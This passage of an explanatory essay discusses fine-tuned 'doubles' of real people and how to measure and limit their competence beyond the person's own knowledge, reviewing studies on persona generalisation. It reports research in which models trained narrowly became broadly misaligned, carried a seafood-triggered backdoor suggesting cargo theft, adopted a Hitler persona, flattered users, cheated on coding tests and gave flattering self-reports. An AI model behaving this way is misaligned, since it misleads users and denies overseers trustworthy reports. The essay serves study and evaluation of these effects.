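In most of these experiments, the training data were more uniform than a private archive, which probably matters a lot. GPT-4o wrote the bad advice on request, producing thousands of answers that were wrong in the same way. When Wang and colleagues fine-tuned on data that people had written naturally, they saw broad misalignment only if the fine-tuned model had become slightly incoherent or the original model was already slightly misaligned. Ten years of messages about rehearsals, birthdays and bus times don't consistently train a model toward one kind of behaviour, so their side effects would probably be weaker.

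Mixed data can also hide an effect. Owain Evans, who took part in the original study, described another experiment in a 2026 interview with Zershaaneh Qureshi for the 80,000 Hours Podcast. His team trained a model on mostly normal recipes, but every fish or seafood dish included a harmful ingredient. When asked how to make money quickly, the model gave sensible advice unless the question mentioned the maritime industry. In that case, it suggested something like stealing cargo from ships. By analogy, a minority of unusual messages in the teacher's archive could change her double's behaviour only on a few related subjects.

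### Ninety harmless facts about one man

*Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors* (2025), by Betley, Cocola and colleagues, including Evans, describes the experiment closest to a persona system. Evans told Qureshi that the team wanted to know whether harmless data could produce broad misalignment. They fine-tuned a GPT model on 90 biographical facts in question-and-answer form, such as a favourite kind of soup or a favourite composer. Each fact was true of many people, but together they fitted Adolf Hitler. The team deliberately left out politics. After training, the model gave its name as Adolf Hitler, gave the name of Hitler's mother, and answered political questions with Hitler's views, including a wish to reclaim territory for Germany.

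A few ordinary facts are enough to identify a person. If one person in five has each of ten tastes, and the tastes are independent, only about one in ten million has all ten. The model had been trained on a great deal of text about Hitler before fine-tuning, so it could fill in the rest of his character. The effect also appeared with US presidents, including early ones with far less written about them online than Hitler.

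Evans's explanation is that training settles on a whole character because some characters are more probable than others, given the text the model learned from. Hardly any characters in that text sabotage Python code but are kind and honest about everything else, while generally malicious characters are common in fiction and history. Similarly, a person with exactly these 90 tastes who is otherwise ChatGPT is a less probable character than Hitler. Evans says this isn't a full explanation, because neural networks can also learn very specific, almost memorised habits without generalising them.

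A person who fine-tunes a double of a public figure should therefore expect the model to add details from pretraining that the fine-tuning data leave out. For a chief executive with a long public record, many of those additions will be accurate. The music teacher has no public record, so facts about her cannot lead the model to her in particular, however many there are. They can still lead it to a type, perhaps an older, retired choir director, and the double would then acquire opinions and habits typical of such people whether or not she has them. A very unlucky combination of facts might lead the model to a better-documented musician.

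*Out-of-Context Abduction* (Imran, Lamb and Atkinson, 2025) examines one step in this process, the inference from behaviour to identity. Abduction means inferring the best explanation for an observation, such as rain from a wet lawn. The experiment used three fictitious chatbots. Pangolin always replies in German, Albatross answers only "yes" or "no" and always wrongly, and Axolotl uses words that begin with vowels. The first two came from an earlier study, and the researchers invented the third. They fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini on 300 questions and answers describing each chatbot, with no examples of the chatbots talking. They then placed sample replies in the conversation, as though the model had written them, and asked the model for its name.

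GPT-4o called itself Pangolin 49% of the time with no replies to go on, and at least 84% of the time after one or more German replies, so the replies reinforced a guess it already favoured. It failed to identify the other two chatbots, and became less likely to call itself Axolotl after seeing Axolotl's style. GPT-4o mini failed with all three, so the two models succeeded in only one of six cases, which is weak evidence of a general ability.

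A second test suits the fine-tuning question better. Imran and colleagues trained two copies of GPT-4o in seven rounds on replies in which a growing share of words began with vowels. One copy had already learned the descriptions of the chatbots and the other hadn't. The copy with the descriptions reached 50% after four rounds, and the other needed all seven. Knowing about a character beforehand seems to make it easier to learn to behave like that character, which fits Evans's account, although the test covers only one strange habit. The tendency of the copy with the descriptions to call itself Axolotl peaked after two rounds and then declined while the habit was still growing, so here too the name and the behaviour did not rise and fall together.

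### A line that predicts the spread

Broad effects would worry a builder less if their size were predictable. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, report that it often is. They fine-tuned five open models, with between 7 and 14 billion weights, to show one of two behaviours. Some models learned to give unsafe advice about medicine or extreme sports, and others learned to flatter users who stated false beliefs about law or medicine. An LLM judge then measured how often each model showed the behaviour on the subject of its training and on subjects absent from the training data, such as cooking, home repairs or finance. The two rates turned out to follow

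Φ⁻¹(p_out) ≈ α + β Φ⁻¹(p_in)

Here p_in is the share of answers that show the behaviour on the trained subject, and p_out is the share on some other subject. Φ (the Greek letter phi) is the cumulative normal distribution. Φ(z) is the fraction of a standard bell curve that lies to the left of z. Its inverse, Φ⁻¹, turns a fraction into a position on the curve, so 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 2.3% becomes about −2. This conversion stretches the scale near 0% and 100%, where a change of one or two points can represent a lot of training. The slope β measures how fast the behaviour rises on the other subject as it rises on the trained one. The intercept α determines how often the behaviour appears on the other subject when it appears in half of the answers on the trained one. That share is Φ(α).

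In one of the models, OLMo-3-7B-Instruct, unsafe behaviour spread from medicine to extreme sports with a slope of 0.82. With that slope and an invented intercept of −0.5, the line gives these predictions:

| Unsafe answers on medicine | Φ⁻¹(p_in) | α + β Φ⁻¹(p_in) | Predicted unsafe answers on extreme sports |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | −1.28 | −1.55 | 6% |
| 50% | 0 | −0.50 | 31% |
| 84% | 0.99 | 0.32 | 62% |
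| 98% | 2.05 | 1.18 | 88% |

Mukherjee and colleagues fitted one line to all five models for each of 14 pairs of subjects. Every line had an R², the share of the variation it accounts for, of at least 0.9. Predicting the behaviour of a model left out of the fit is harder. When the researchers fitted the line to four models and tested it on the fifth, the median R² was 0.94 for flattery but 0.67 for unsafe advice. A prediction can fail when the left-out model's slope differs from the others'. OLMo's slope was 0.16 when it was trained on extreme sports and tested on medicine, against 0.39 to 0.66 for the other four models.

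The line barely moved when the researchers changed the usual training settings. They varied the learning rate, which controls the size of each update, from one hundred-millionth to one hundredth, and the thickness of the LoRA matrices from 1 to 256. These changes mostly moved a model along the line, so models that learned the behaviour less strongly also showed less spread. In the 14-billion-weight Qwen model, slopes for unsafe advice under LoRA and under full fine-tuning differed by at most 0.13, so LoRA's small size does not protect against side effects. Training only the later layers of the network did lower the slope for unsafe advice.

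Flattery spread almost completely. Its points lay close to the line where p_out equals p_in, meaning that the models flattered about as often on questions about finance or sport as on the law questions they had trained on. The two behaviours in the study had quite different slopes, and a style of joking may have another, so we can't assume from flattery alone that the teacher's double would joke about bars of rest as often in tax answers as in piano lessons.

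The equation cannot be applied to the tax answer itself, because it relates how often a behaviour appears on one subject to how often the same behaviour appears on another, and the teacher's messages contain no capital gains calculations for p_in to measure. The closest thing in them is her manner of answering. After thirty-five years of teaching, she probably tells people how to finger a scale without adding that they should consult a professional. If this directness carries over to other subjects, her double will be just as direct with the nephew about his house, and he may mistake that directness for expertise whether the figure is right or wrong.

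### Spread from one prompt to another

Mukherjee and colleagues measured spread between subjects. Behaviour can also spread between prompts, so that a habit learned under one set of instructions appears under others. OpenAI rewarded a fondness for goblins under a "nerdy" persona and later found it outside that persona. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) proposes that the default assistant persona underlies and influences all the other characters a model plays. On this account, if the training prompt evokes a character close to the default persona, training changes that shared persona and the new habit spreads. If the prompt evokes a more distant character, the habit should stay mostly confined to that prompt.

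They tested this on 120 fine-tuned models, made from two open models, four behaviours and 15 training prompts. The behaviours were mentioning goblins, reasoning briefly, flattering the user and cheating on coding tests. For each fine-tuned model, the researchers calculated a narrowness score:

narrowness = rate of the behaviour under the training prompt − average rate under the other prompts

A model that learned to mention goblins under the prompt "You are a helpful assistant" mentioned them in 56.0% of its answers under that prompt and 39.4% under the other prompts. The difference, 16.6 points, is the measure of narrowness. To measure how far each prompt's character was from the default, the researchers ran 10,000 web texts through the model under each prompt before any fine-tuning, averaged the model's internal activity for each prompt, and compared the averages.

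The further a training prompt was from the default persona, the more the behaviour tended to stay confined to that prompt. The correlation, averaged over the four behaviours, was 0.72 for Qwen3-4B and 0.59 for Llama-3.1-8B. Squaring these suggests that distance accounts for about half of the variation in the first model and a third in the second. Zhao and colleagues warn that the relationship isn't linear on every data set, and that distance can be used to rank prompts by how much they will contain a behaviour but not to predict how far the behaviour will spread. Because a third factor could explain the correlation, they also trained a model to answer under a "Playful Mentor" prompt as it would by default, and then taught it to cheat on coding tests under that prompt. The narrowness of the cheating fell from 18.5 points to −0.1, which means that the cheating spread everywhere.

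In a smaller test in the same study, instructions only partly overrode the model's default behaviour. The researchers told an ordinary Qwen3-4B to accept harmful requests, and it still refused about a quarter of them. After they trained it to accept all such requests, an instruction to refuse them reduced acceptance only to 26.2%. The helpfulness that leads a double to work out someone's tax is also a default tendency, so a prompt that says "you are a retired music teacher" may leave much of it in place.

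For the teacher's double, the choice of training prompt matters less than these correlations might suggest. The family always uses the double under the prompt that names her, and the supplier probably trained it under a similar one. When the nephew asks about his house, the subject changes but the prompt stays the same, so even a habit that appears only under that prompt can still appear in the answer. The training prompt would matter more if the supplier later rewrote the instructions or reused the same weights in another product.

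### How an imitation can outplay its original

A persona system may also do better than the person at something the person does all the time. This can happen without any shift of character, because a model can leave out mistakes that the person makes at random.

A setting called temperature determines how a model chooses each next word. At a temperature of 1, it picks each word with the probability it assigned to that word. At lower temperatures it favours the more likely words, and close to 0 it nearly always picks the most likely one. At temperature τ, the model raises each probability to the power 1/τ and rescales the results so that they add up to 1.

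Suppose that, in a certain kind of position, a chess player finds the right move 60% of the time and plays each of four wrong moves 10% of the time. A perfect imitation at temperature 1 is also right 60% of the time. At temperature 0.5, the model squares the probabilities, which gives 0.36 for the right move and 0.01 for each wrong one. Dividing by their total of 0.40 gives the right move a probability of 90%. An imitation that always picks the most likely move is always right in these positions, even though it learned only from this player.

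This depends on the player's errors being scattered. If a fixed misconception leads the player to make the same wrong move in some endgame 60% of the time and the right one 30% of the time, an imitation that always picks the most likely move will be wrong every time, and so do worse than the player.

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) proved a version of this in *Transcendence*. Under their assumptions, a model that imitates several people at temperature 1 can't beat the best of them, because its play is an average of theirs. At a low enough temperature it can, and a model that imitates only one person can beat that person if their errors are random. To test this, the researchers trained small models from scratch on the written moves of human chess games from Lichess, without telling them the rules. One model was trained only on games by players rated up to 1000, another up to 1300 and another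 up to 1500. At a temperature close to 0, the first two played at a level of about 1500, well above anyone in their training data, while the third did not play better than the players it learned from. The researchers think this is because stronger players' errors vary less, and they found less variety in the moves of the higher-rated groups. Most of the improvement came from a small number of positions, as one would expect if the model was mainly avoiding blunders.

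These models learned only from the games and had no inherited skill, so the experiment clearly shows that imitation alone can produce performance beyond the people imitated. The result applies less clearly to a double. The chess models learned from a great many players, whose different mistakes partly cancel out, whereas a double learns from one person, whose mistakes are more likely to be habits. A double may still outperform that person to some degree. If the music teacher occasionally gets a note wrong when transposing parts for her choir, her double may transpose without mistakes, which would count as off-profile competence even though she knows the subject well.

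Sampling at a low temperature can't explain the tax answer. The teacher never attempted a capital gains calculation, so her messages contain no scattered errors in such calculations for a low temperature to remove. Zhang and colleagues describe the effect as removing errors, and say it offers no evidence that a model finds solutions human experts can't.

### Whether expert skills spread like traits

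Nearly everything that spread in these experiments was a trait, a style or a set of values: malice, recklessness, flattery, an interest in goblins, a dictator's politics. The underlying model could already produce each of these, and fine-tuning changed how often it did. GPT-4o could describe a Ponzi scheme before it was trained on bad car maintenance advice. The name of Hitler's mother wasn't among the 90 facts, so it came from the model's earlier training, and fine-tuning only made the model give it as its own mother's name. Skill at tax is different because the model either can or can't do the calculation. Changing a model's character won't supply the date-of-death rule if its training never included it.

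Fine-tuning can add knowledge that is in the training data. Imran and colleagues partly invented the chatbots in their study, and only models trained on the descriptions could name them. It is harder to show that fine-tuning adds skill, even in the subject of the training. When Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on programming problems by reinforcement learning, its accuracy under the training prompt rose from 38.0% to 45.4%. But with no system prompt, the model scored 43.3% before training, and training did not change that score. Most of the apparent gain may therefore be skill that the training prompt had been suppressing.

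Joshi and colleagues (2024), whom Mukherjee and colleagues cite, found that training a model on true answers made it more accurate on questions outside the training subjects. This is the closest result to expertise spreading across subjects, but the model need not have learned any new facts about those subjects. If it had already read both the truth and the popular misconception, it could become more accurate simply by choosing the truth more often, as a careful character would. The character explanation would therefore predict this result.

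OpenAI suggests predicting side effects by asking what sort of person would do well at the training task and how that person would behave elsewhere. The sort of person who writes the music teacher's messages would tell the nephew to ask an accountant, so if her character took over completely, fine-tuning would make the double less competent at tax. Fine-tuning would instead push a confident chief executive's double towards answering, because the sort of person who writes like that would offer an answer to any question. None of these experiments tested either prediction on a real person's archive. If both predictions hold, the direction of an induced change depends on whom the system imitates, and executives' doubles are the greater concern.

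An inherited skill and a change induced by fine-tuning can also both contribute to the same answer. Suppose the underlying model can do the nephew's sum but usually lists general considerations and recommends a tax adviser. Her messages are short and direct, so fine-tuning on them teaches the model to give a figure. The model already had the tax skill, but the nephew sees it because of the fine-tuning. A supplier who asked the underlying model the same question once and took its vague reply as a lack of skill would wrongly conclude that fine-tuning had created the skill.

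## Writing the profile and testing the system against it

To find out where the double's tax skill came from, the family's supplier needs a profile of what the music teacher knows. It also needs scores for the teacher, the underlying model and the finished system on the same questions. The profile has to be written before the family sees the double's answers, because a family that has just read its excellent advice on roses may wrongly remember that the teacher was always good with plants.

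### What goes into a profile

A profile records the person's level in each subject and the evidence for it. The levels need definitions that a stranger could apply, and four are probably enough for a family: "none", "aware" (she has heard of the subject and knows roughly what it is about), "routine" (she can handle ordinary cases) and "expert". A fifth value, "unknown", means that nobody has established her level. The profile has a cut-off date, such as 31 December 2025, and describes her as she was on that day.

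| Subject | Level | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Piano technique | expert | 35 years of teaching, recorded lessons |
| Transposing parts for choir | routine, with occasional slips | her handwritten scores |
| Working out US tax on inherited property | none | her own account, a short test |
| Ending a lease | unknown | a lawyer's emails to her, nothing in her own words |
| Pruning roses | unknown | no evidence either way |

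Narrow subjects work best, since "tax" would cover both the deductions on her payslip, which she understands, and capital gains, which she doesn't. It also helps to separate facts from skills, as *Toward a Benchmark for Controllable Simulation of Imperfect Students* (Apartsin, Sason and Aperstein, 2026) does for simulated pupils. She can either state the date-of-death rule or she can't, but people often have only part of a skill, because a skill covers many related problems. The entry for a skill should therefore describe a task, such as working out a gain from a purchase price, a value at death and a sale price.

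A supplier can base the minimum contents of a profile on the epistemic state specification that Yuan and colleagues proposed for simulated pupils. It has four levels above E0, which is "unspecified". At E1, the builder names the specific things the learner does not know and identifies what enforces the limit, such as a line in the prompt. E2 adds a record of what the learner has picked up so far and a rule for updating it. E3 adds a list of misconceptions that produce the same error on similar problems. E4 requires the builder to fit all of this to data from real learners. A system qualifies for a level only if it also meets every level below it.

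This ladder suits pupils better than a retired teacher. Her double should stay as she was on the cut-off date, so it has nothing to update, fails E2 and can never formally rise above E1, however carefully the family lists her misconceptions. Yuan and colleagues don't seem to apply the rule strictly, since one of their E3 examples answers multiple-choice questions from fixed profiles. The sensible course is to meet E1 in full, then add the list of misconceptions from E3 and the comparison with real data from E4. The specification is a proposal, and its designers ran no experiments to check whether it reduces competence leakage.

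Most of the work on the profile goes into the evidence for it. An archive like the teacher's can show what she knows but is poor evidence of what she doesn't. *Individual Text Corpora Predict User-Specific Knowledge* (Wigbels, Abusaleh and colleagues, 2026) found this using the Google search histories of 316 German-speaking adults and the text of the pages they had visited. Each person answered 36 multiple-choice questions. A small model, Qwen3-1.7B, then answered on each person's behalf, using passages retrieved from that person's pages. It chose the same option as the person 31% of the time, against 25% by chance. Its predictions of which questions a person would get right were correct only 54% of the time, while assuming that everyone gets everything right would have been correct 64% of the time.

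Like the teacher's messages, search histories don't show what a person doesn't know. Wigbels and colleagues add that visiting a page doesn't prove knowledge, because people often look up things they haven't memorized. Predictions improved with archive size only among the largest 30% of archives, those above about five million tokens. The teacher's 730,000 words come to roughly one million tokens. A stronger model might get more out of the same archive, but for now a profile written from messages alone should mark many topics "unknown".

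The supplier can fix this by asking the teacher what she knows and testing her where it matters. People sometimes claim knowledge they don't have, so psychologists mix invented terms into their questionnaires and count how many a person claims to recognise. If the teacher says she is familiar with two made-up tax rules, the supplier has reason to trust her other self-ratings less.

### Hard cases

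General knowledge is the largest gap in any profile, because nobody will write down that the teacher knows the boiling point of water. A default entry such as "as most adults with her schooling" can cover it, but most adults know less than one might expect. A representative sample of 1,134 Germans averaged 59% on the 12 of Wigbels and colleagues' questions that came from a published test. The same holds for children. In *"Act Like a 5th Grader" is Not Enough* (2026), real pupils averaged 68.7% on a set of reading questions, while language models told to answer like a typical pupil got almost all of them right.

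A single correct answer to an everyday question is consistent with the profile, but a long run of correct answers may not be. Someone who knows 60% of such facts would get twelve out of twelve right about once in 460 attempts (0.6¹² ≈ 0.002). The supplier should therefore ask general-knowledge questions in batches and judge the total score.

The teacher may have a hobby that her profile doesn't record, so the supplier can't tell whether the double's advice on climbing roses fits her until someone asks her. If she has died, her sister or neighbour may remember whether she grew roses. If nobody does, the entry stays "unknown", and the supplier shouldn't count the rose answer as a fault or a success.

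The person may learn new things after the profile's cut-off date. If the teacher took up bridge in the spring of 2026, skilled bidding by her double is off-profile, even if she can now bid as well herself, because the profile describes her in December 2025. The family can move the date forward, but they then need to review the other entries too, or the profile will mix what she knew at different times. She will also sit any test after the cut-off, so the supplier should ask when she learned the things she gets right. If the underlying model's training data end after her cut-off date, the double may discuss news that she couldn't have heard by then. *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (2026) lists grounding in time among the areas where such twins are hardest to defend.

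The profile should list languages separately from subjects. If a cousin in Lisbon asks in Portuguese how to finger a scale, and the double replies in fluent Portuguese, the piano advice fits the profile but the teacher could not have given it in that language. The family may still want the cousin to be able to use the double, so they can record Portuguese as a permitted exception and leave the teacher's level at "none". One level per language may also be too coarse. After years of conducting Schubert, the teacher pronounces German beautifully but doesn't speak it well enough to order a coffee.

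### Choosing the questions

Questions from published tests can inflate a model's score, because its training text may include them. On 12 published questions, Wigbels and colleagues' fine-tuned Qwen3-1.7B scored 81% and their participants scored 63%. On 24 new questions, the model scored 60% and the participants 65%. The two sets may differ in other ways, but the researchers suspect that the published questions were in the model's training text. A supplier should write new questions and check that none of them appears in the teacher's archive.

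One question is too few to establish a skill. Yuan and colleagues want a simulated pupil's behaviour to stay stable when someone rewords a question or asks an equivalent one. An equivalent of the nephew's question might involve inherited shares that were bought for $12,000, worth $50,000 at the owner's death and sold for $47,000, a loss of $3,000. A model that has only memorised that heirs "pay tax on the increase" will get this wrong.

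The set should also include subjects that the teacher knows well, because fine-tuning can damage the system's knowledge of them. It needs both multiple-choice questions that force an answer, which measure what the system can do, and open questions in ordinary chat, which show what the nephew would see. A double that replies "No idea, ask Martin" in chat but picks the right option when it has to choose still has the skill, but it imitates her well in conversation.

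### Comparing the person, the model and the system

The supplier gives the questions to the teacher, to the underlying model and to the fine-tuned system. The underlying model must have the same prompt and the same retrieved passages as the finished system. Otherwise a difference between them could come from the prompt, or from the lawyer's emails, and not from the training. Two subtractions follow:

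excess over the person = system's score − person's score

change from the underlying model = system's score − underlying model's score

The excess measures competence outside the teacher's profile, and the change measures what fine-tuning did. If the teacher has died or doesn't want to take tests, the supplier can still measure the change.

| Excess over the person | Change from the underlying model | What it implies |
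|---|---|---|
| large | near zero | inherited skill |
| large | clearly positive | fine-tuning raised performance, by adding skill or by drawing out skill the model already had |
| large | clearly negative | inherited skill, partly suppressed |
| near zero | clearly negative | fine-tuning brought the system down to about the person's level |
| near zero | near zero | no sign of off-profile competence in this subject |
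| clearly negative | clearly negative | fine-tuning damaged something the person can do |

Without such baselines, a score is hard to interpret. Apartsin and colleagues give the example of a simulated pupil that scores 50% on a skill it is supposed to lack. The instructions may be partly working, the questions may be hard for the model even without them, or a faulty method may sometimes produce the right answer.

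In the invented example, the supplier writes 200 four-option questions on tax law and collects 200 chess puzzles. The teacher answers 60 of the tax questions, chosen at random, before she wants to stop. She skips the puzzles because she doesn't play chess.

| | Tax law | Chess puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| The teacher | 18 of 60 (30%, ±12 points) | not tested |
| Underlying model | 156 of 200 (78%) | 80 of 200 (40%) |
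| Fine-tuned system | 148 of 200 (74%) | 116 of 200 (58%) |
| Change from the underlying model | −4 points (±8) | +18 points (±10) |

These are 95% margins. For a single score p on n questions, the margin is 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), and for the difference between two scores it is

1.96 × √(p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂)

On tax, the system scored 44 points (±13) higher than the teacher, so it clearly has a skill that she lacks. She would have scored about 25% by guessing. The underlying model was already 48 points ahead of her, and fine-tuning changed that lead by −4 points (range −12 to +4), which gives no sign that fine-tuning added skill. Apartsin and colleagues also express a drop as a share of the baseline score. By that measure, fine-tuning removed about 5% of the model's performance on tax (4 points out of 78), and it would have had to remove 62% to bring the model down to the teacher's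 score.

The margin of ±8 is wider than it needs to be, because the formula treats the two sets of answers as unrelated. Both systems answered the same 200 questions, so the supplier can compare them question by question. Suppose the fine-tuned system got 14 questions wrong that the underlying model got right, and 6 right that the underlying model got wrong. The change is still −4 points, but it depends only on those 20 questions, and the margin shrinks to about ±4. At this rate of disagreement, the supplier needs roughly 150 shared questions for a margin of ±5 points, compared with almost 600 per system if the two systems answered different questions. Asking every question ten times makes each score steadier, but it narrows the margin less than asking 2,000 different questions would, because repeated answers to one question tend to agree.

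The chess score rose by 18 points (±10), which is too much to put down to chance, so fine-tuning on the teacher's messages did improve performance on a subject she never wrote about. But it may not have added any chess skill. Before fine-tuning, the persona prompt may have suppressed chess skill the model already had, or the model may have lost puzzles by writing its moves in the wrong notation. In the experiment by Zhao and colleagues, most of a similar gain seemed to come from skill that the prompt had been suppressing.

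Wigbels and colleagues came across an even simpler way to produce a gain when fine-tuning raised Qwen3-1.7B's score from 81.1% to 100% in a preliminary check. The correct option in that set of questions was always A, so a model could have scored 100% by learning to answer "A". They noticed this and retrained the model with the correct answers in random positions.

So the supplier has to retest the underlying model using the best prompts anyone can find, with no persona, clear instructions about notation, a few solved puzzles as examples, and room to work through the position. It should choose the prompts on one set of puzzles and score them on another, since the best of twenty prompts on a single set will look good partly by luck. If the underlying model then solves 112 of 200 fresh puzzles (56%), it already had the skill and fine-tuning drew it out. If it stays near 40% whatever the prompt,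 the case that fine-tuning added the skill becomes much stronger, and the supplier should check the training data next.

Those data may include other people's records. For *StudentSim*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained imitations of individual learners in two stages, because one person's records are usually too few. For chess, they trained a base model on 100,000 records of 100 players, then specialised a copy to each of 30 players on 1,000 of that player's own records. If the family's supplier also trains first on many customers' archives, the double may have learned its chess from a stranger's records. The supplier would then also need to score the model as it was after the first stage.

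An excess near zero doesn't guarantee a good imitation either, because a double could match the teacher's 30% by getting a different 30% right. Yang and colleagues therefore scored their chess imitations on how often each one chose the player's actual move, good or bad. Their fine-tuned systems did so 51% of the time, and GPT-5.4, given only a prompt, did so 23% of the time.

### Scoring answers and testing in conversation

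Open answers need at least two separate marks. One is for correctness, judged against an answer that a tax professional has approved, and the other is for claimed expertise, which covers whether the answer mentions credentials or experience and how certain it sounds. With a single mark for "expert-sounding answer", a correct $10,000 and a confident $230,000 would get the same mark. The supplier can also use invented terms to find false expertise without a tax professional, for example when the nephew asks about a relief that doesn't exist and the double explains how to claim it. "Ask Martin" should have its own category, because a mark for correctness alone would count it as a failure.

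The supplier should ask some of the questions at the start of a conversation and others after half an hour of chat, since Xu and colleagues saw more leakage in conversation than on single questions. Replaying the same recorded chat to both systems keeps the comparison fair, but one of them then has to continue from remarks it didn't make. Letting each system write its own side is closer to real use, but the conversations diverge, and the nephew's scripted lines soon no longer fit. Xu and colleagues had another model, GPT-5, adjust the human side just enough to keep it coherent. The supplier should probably do both.

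### Checking the judge

Asking two systems 200 open questions, once cold and once in conversation, produces 800 answers, and few families will pay a tax professional to read them all. An LLM judge can read most of them if somebody checks the judge first. Yuan and colleagues warn that fluent, confident text can mislead automated judges, and cite work on scientific reasoning in which such judges matched experts' preferences only about 65% of the time.

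Xu and colleagues took more care over judging than most. Four models (Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro) judged each case independently, using the pupil's profile and written criteria. At least three of the four agreed in 78% of cases when classifying known violations, and in 86% when deciding whether a new answer violated the profile. The researchers settled the remaining cases by hand and also checked a sample of the agreed ones. Human reviewers agreed with the models on 93% of 30 classifications and 81% of about 200 decisions on new answers.

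The 81% should worry anyone who plans to rely on a panel of judges. It covers only the cases on which at least three judges agreed, presumably the easier ones, and people still disagreed with about one verdict in five. The 93% rests on so few cases that the true figure could be anywhere from about 79% to 98%. All the tested models and two of the four judges came from OpenAI, and GPT-5.5 judged some of its own answers.

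In the three-way comparison, it matters most that the judge has the same error rates on both systems. Suppose a judge accepts 90% of correct answers and 10% of incorrect ones. If it does this for both systems, a real difference of 18 points will appear as about 14, which is a tolerable error. Now suppose that both systems are right 40% of the time, but fine-tuning has made one of them more confident, and the judge accepts 25% of that system's wrong answers. The underlying model will appear to score 42% and the fine-tuned system 51%, even though they are equally accurate. The supplier should therefore have a person mark a random sample of answers from each system, without knowing which system wrote them, and use the marks to calculate the judge's error rates for each system.

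### Why a good likeness proves little

*AgentPersonaBench* (2026), a set of tests for simulated users, found little relation between how well a model kept to a persona and how competent it was at the task. But suppliers would rather show that a double sounds like its subject, which is easier to test and makes a better demonstration.

In *When a Kindergartener Solves Calculus*, Sarapat, Ruangtanusak and colleagues (2026) measured both voice and skill. They gave three small open models 1,568 multiple-choice exam questions, from elementary school to A-level, and had the models answer in roles from kindergartener to university teacher. They scored the answers against the answer key and had an LLM judge rate how well the language suited the role, from 0 to 2.

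| Model | Accuracy with no role | Accuracy in a role | Accuracy on questions above the role's level | Voice (0–2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-E4B | 89.0% | 88.4% | 84.4% | 1.39 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 91.6% | 91.5% | 89.8% | 1.50 |
| OLMo-3-7B | 85.9% | 85.3% | 81.1% | 1.22 |

Giving the model a role changed its language but barely changed its accuracy. When the researchers added a description of the role's abilities and way of speaking, Qwen's voice score rose from 1.50 to 1.75, while its accuracy on questions above the role's level fell only from 89.8% to 87.3%. A likeness test would have shown a clear improvement. The roles were stock characters, and a single small model judged the voices, but it is hard to see why including a real person's jokes in the profile would do more to stop a model from solving algebra problems that the person could not.

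Scores for how closely a twin's answers match a person's can be just as uninformative. Peng and colleagues also built twins from 14 demographic facts alone, such as age, income and religion. These scored 0.746, just short of the full twins' 0.748.

### Why asking the system is weak evidence

The easiest test is to ask the double whether it understands capital gains tax. A good imitation will say no, because the teacher would, even if the system can calculate the tax.

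Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Ignore What They Know?*, found that simulated survey respondents denied knowing about items but still rated them as if they knew something about them. The researchers told models to play people who had never heard of some obscure but real product, chemical or organisation. They asked two of the models 96 times each whether they knew the item, and both answered no every time. In a separate experiment, five models playing such people used a seven-point scale to rate real items and invented ones with similar names, such as psyllium husk and "Psyllyer humb". Real items with a good record scored 0.32 points higher than their invented counterparts, and real household chemicals with known hazards scored 0.57 points lower than theirs. The differences are small, and some may come from the sound of the names, which the researchers could not match perfectly,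 but the models consistently rated the good items higher.

Perhaps the supplier could ask the model to step out of the role and describe its own abilities. Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, tested how far such descriptions can be trusted. They measured how twelve model versions behaved under various conditions in nine evaluations, which covered areas such as flattery, lying under pressure and exam performance. In the flattery evaluation, for example, each condition was an exam subject, and they measured how often a model abandoned a correct answer when the user pushed back. They then used fifteen methods to predict these measurements, many of which involved asking the model itself, and calculated the correlation between the predictions and the measurements, where 1 would be perfect and 0 would be useless.

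When models predicted their own behaviour from a description of the situation, their predictions correlated with that behaviour at 0.04. The correlation rose to 0.19 when they saw their own past results and to 0.24 when they saw the exact test questions. But when Blandfort and Pawar showed the models the same questions and asked what "capable AI agents in general" would do, the answers predicted each model's behaviour about equally well, at 0.28. The average of other models' predictions about themselves predicted it better, at 0.35. The models' predictions about themselves seem to reflect a rough pattern of how AI assistants behave, and little that is specific to each model.

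The one reliable effect of asking about "you" was to make the answers more flattering. Models put their own rates 15 points lower than a generic agent's on the six evaluations where a high rate is harmful, and they predicted higher exam scores for themselves. Larger models were not detectably better at describing themselves, though the study could have missed a small improvement. Fine-tuning four models on records of their own behaviour did not solve the problem either. The models learned to predict some of that behaviour, but the training also changed how they behaved, so their predictions partly described the models as they were before training.

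The study has limits that matter for a double. None of the models was imitating a particular person, all nine evaluations were public, and the researchers couldn't tell whether the models recognised them as tests. Exam performance, the evaluation closest to the tax question, is also the one where results are least specific to each model, because models largely find the same subjects hard. On that evaluation, models' self-reports from a description correlated with their actual scores at 0.06, while the average score of the other models correlated at 0.83. A supplier who wants a quick guess at whether the double can do tax would learn more from other models' results on tax questions than from the double's self-reports.

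## Keeping the system within what the person knows

If the supplier's comparison shows that the music teacher's double inherited its tax skill, training on more of her messages is unlikely to remove it. The supplier can still try to keep the skill from showing. The simplest measures change only what the model reads before it answers, and the most drastic are attempts to remove the skill from the model's weights.

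### Instructions and restricted sources

A supplier would normally start by putting the profile in the prompt, with lines such as "You can't work out capital gains. If someone asks, tell them to ring Martin." A line like this takes a minute to write and costs almost nothing to run.

Apartsin and colleagues tested a systematic version of this. They gave models a list of school maths skills, each marked as retained or forgotten, and found that a prompt can suppress some skills while leaving others in place, though how well this worked depended on the model. They argue that skills are harder to suppress than facts because a skill has no clear boundary. For example, the supplier can block the double from stating the date-of-death rule, but the nephew can ask for the same calculation in many ways without mentioning the rule.

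*HACHIMI-II* (Jiang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) found written limits much less effective in simulations of students taking the science section of Brazil's national secondary-school exam. The weakest third of the real students answered 22% of the questions correctly. A large open model, Qwen3.5-397B, scored 83% when it role-played those students, 81% with added limits on their knowledge and reasoning, and 78% with a profile of each student.

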